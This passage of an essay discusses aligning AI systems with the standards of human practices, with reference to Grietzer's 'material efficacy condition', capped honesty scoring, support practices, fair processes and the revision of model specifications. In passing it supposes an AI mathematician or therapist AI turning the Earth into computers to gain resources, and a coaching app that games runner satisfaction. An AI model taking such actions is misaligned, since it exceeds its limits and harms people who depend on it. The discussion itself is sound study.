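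The formula works only for practices that meet what Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. Excellent work in the practice has to lead reliably to more excellent work, about as well as anything else people could do. He takes this idea from Tao's account of good mathematics and illustrates it with acting. Someone who wants to become a great actor could first become President of the United States, since great directors would then want to work with her. Or she could start in a regional theatre, act well, and attract better directors who help her act better still. If the second route works about as well, actors don't need to seek power first.

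The condition could help people notice that a tool has made a standard out of date, though he doesn't use it this way. For example, mathematicians could ask whether solving famous problems still leads to more good mathematics if AI systems produce solutions that nobody learns from.

Qualities like honesty and kindness apply to everything a system does, so Grietzer gives a separate rule for them. The system scores an action by how honest it is, for example, and adds a smaller score for how much honesty it can expect from itself in future. Both scores have an upper limit. We can invent some options for a system that can give up to 10 points for honesty now and up to 4 for honesty later:

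| Option | Honesty now | Honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete answer | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| A slightly less open answer that helps the system stay honest | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A lie that stops anyone from ever making the system dishonest | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The system can accept a small loss of honesty now for a large gain later, but it won't lie to protect its own honesty. If the score for the future had no limit, lying could easily score higher than telling the truth.

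This rule could restrain the coaching app that makes runners easier to please, but only if its developers have described good coaching properly. If they measure coaching by how satisfied the runners are today, the app can score highly without looking ahead. Grietzer suggests improving the description in rounds. Developers would train a system on a first description of the quality they want, use the trained system to help produce another description, ask human experts whether it is better, and then repeat the process. Each round would let experts add what they had learned from a new tool. Grietzer reports no experiments with this proposal.

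He thinks AI alignment research should focus mainly on support practices, activities such as coaching, therapy and fundraising that help another practice do well. A couples' therapist works on a relationship without being part of it. A good coach can help a runner pursue her own aims without deciding for her that pace matters most.

But Grietzer's examples of support also include inventing equipment, and equipment can change a practice even when the inventor only wants to help. Whoever recommended the first watch to the running club presumably wasn't trying to end races judged by feel. So even if an AI system avoids choosing the club's standards, it will sometimes affect them by suggesting new equipment. It could at least tell the runners what else the watch may change, and make it easy to train without one.

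Laukkonen and colleagues describe a measure they call scaffolded success, which would suit this kind of help. A system does well if it helps someone finish a task and also builds the skills that person needs to do it alone later, or to supervise it as an expert. A navigation assistant in Igloolik could ask a traveller to read the snowdrifts before it showed her the route, though she wouldn't welcome this in a storm. The measure also depends on the assumption that the old skill is still worth learning, which people often dispute when a new tool arrives.

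### When the practice is at fault

Supporting a practice on its own terms is a bad idea if those terms are bad. Every duel showed other gentlemen what honour required of them, so duelling may have met Grietzer's condition for a long time. An assistant that supported duelling on its own terms would have helped them choose pistols. When Elizabeth Blackwell applied to Geneva Medical College, the students treated her application as a joke, and an assistant that followed their standards would have done the same.

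Grietzer treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and relies on general virtues to prevent harm. He wants people and AI systems to go about every practice kindly, honestly, peacefully and so on. That would rule out helping two men duel over an insult, and should have got Blackwell a fair hearing. General virtues are less useful in ordinary disputes. A commenter on *aligning to virtues*, a LessWrong post about a similar proposal, points out that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree enormously about how to apply them. Everyone at FINA could have been honest and respectful and still disagreed about how much buoyancy to allow a swimsuit.

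The limits of a practice are often unclear too. A mathematician is doing mathematics when she writes a proof, but perhaps not when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it searches the web for papers or turns the whole Earth into computers. He thinks mathematics probably has natural limits that exclude taking over a planet, and that these limits would be more stable if a separate support practice handled getting resources. But he recognizes that support practices have the same problem. A marriage-therapist AI on Mars might be an excellent therapist to one couple and still destroy the Earth to get the computing power to help them.

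He also asks how people should decide whether to allow performance-enhancing drugs in a practice, a decision much like whether to allow a new tool. He answers that they should decide carefully, respectfully, accountably and so on. This is good advice about how to conduct the argument, but it leaves open who should take part and who has the final say.

A reader on Grietzer's newsletter page raises a different objection, which is that Grietzer would impose human virtues on machines from outside, even though he thinks outsiders damage a practice when they impose their own criteria on it. This is a fair challenge to his claim that acting in this way is natural for AI systems. It matters less for support practices, because every newcomer to chess or baseball starts by accepting other people's standards, and a system that helps a practice has to learn the standards of the people it helps.

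### Agreeing on how to decide

If people can't agree on the goods, they may still agree on how to settle the question. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process. Laukkonen and colleagues connect this with the idea that the right standards depend on a system's role, so an AI tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching and an AI mediator should be impartial. The process should include everyone with a stake in the result. When a new surgical instrument arrived, patients as well as surgeons would help decide what an AI surgical assistant should count as good work.

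Großmann's objection that people would first have to define a fair process still applies. But people can accept a vote as fair even if they dislike its result, so they may need to agree on less to define a fair process than to define good surgery. A process can also stay the same while tools change, so the same committee could consider keyhole surgery one year and a surgical robot ten years later.

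Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to protect the conditions that any community needs in order to discuss and change its values. They think flourishing varies with culture, age, circumstances and technology, so no fixed description of it is adequate. An assistant that followed their advice would only have to avoid making it harder for the older member to say what she misses, or for the others to take her seriously. It wouldn't have to predict that runners would come to love personal bests.

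This is still a choice of values. Some traditions put stability or authority ahead of open discussion, and Laukkonen and colleagues admit that designers can't find a neutral position between them. Their approach also gives little help when a practice needs an answer quickly. If doctors need to know this week whether a new instrument is safe, evidence about patients will help them more than a better discussion.

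More ambitiously, an AI system could learn how values have changed and use this to anticipate what comes next. ProgressGym, which Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, is a set of tests for this based on nine centuries of historical text. Some test whether a system can follow values as they change, and others test whether it can predict the next change. A third group covers the feedback between people and AI systems. Qiu later led a study of this feedback, *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

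Even an accurate prediction that values will change would not show that the change was good, because values can get worse as steadily as they get better. Trends can also mislead. Someone in 1790 who had seen pistols replace swords and duellists stand further apart might have predicted that duels would keep getting safer, but duelling died out. And if MacIntyre is right that Rembrandt's portraits were inconceivable before he painted them, no one could have predicted from earlier trends what would be good about them. An AI system could use predictions to warn people that their standards may soon change, but it would need some other reason to prefer the new standards.

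### Who gets to revise the values?

Developers already revise the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and expects to keep changing it. OpenAI first released a similar document, the Model Spec, in May 2024, and a December 2025 update added instructions to love humanity, be curious and be warm. Laukkonen and colleagues compare such documents to the numbered technical proposals that engineers used to develop the internet. Anyone could read those proposals and comment on them.

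OpenAI has also surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where their views differed from its existing policy. It rejected some of their proposals as too risky, including custom political content. The survey shows that a developer can update a specification in response to what people think, though OpenAI kept the final decision. Later surveys will reach more people whose views AI systems may already have influenced.

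Laukkonen and colleagues point out that models need fairly stable values, because some users try to talk them into helping with harmful plans. A model that changed its standards whenever someone offered a clever argument would be easy to exploit. This is a good reason for people to revise a model's standards slowly and in public, even though those standards will then be somewhat out of date when a new tool spreads quickly.

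A single document for everyone may also exclude unusual standards. Laukkonen and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and others, who found that after standard alignment training, models gave less varied answers that matched the range of human opinion less well. One alternative is to combine a general model with small models that represent particular communities. Developers can add a new community without retraining the general model, so archers could update their own standards without waiting for a company to revise its constitution.

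Any of these arrangements needs an organisation to run it. In *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* (The New Atlantis, 2026), Brian Boyd replies to Dominic Burbidge, who had used MacIntyre to argue that AI ethics depends on virtuous programmers. Boyd agrees that it needs them, but says that MacIntyre's practices also need well-ordered institutions, with leaders who understand how the goods of their field fit into a good life as a whole. As an example, he accuses OpenAI of pushing out many of the programmers who shared its early ideals as it became more commercial. He wants companies that make a profit only as a result of helping people flourish.

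It is hard to see what would keep such a company committed to flourishing if a rival earned more by ignoring it. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection turns into daily active users for a platform, then into advertising and finally into quarterly revenue. They suggest that an intermediary could bargain for thousands of users at once and pay AI companies according to how much those users benefited, judged by the users' own values. That would give companies a better incentive, but the intermediary would have to measure the benefit, and how to do this without inviting manipulation is, in their view, an open question. If it paid the coaching app's maker for users' personal bests, for example, the company would have reason to pursue them even when they didn't benefit the users.

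Laukkonen and colleagues would rather let communities write their own standards, copy and adapt other communities' standards, and leave when they disagree. This suits a running club better than a hospital, because a surgeon can't opt out of caring whether patients recover. It has limits even in the club, where the older member could tell her own assistant to ignore pace but would still need someone to race her up the hill.
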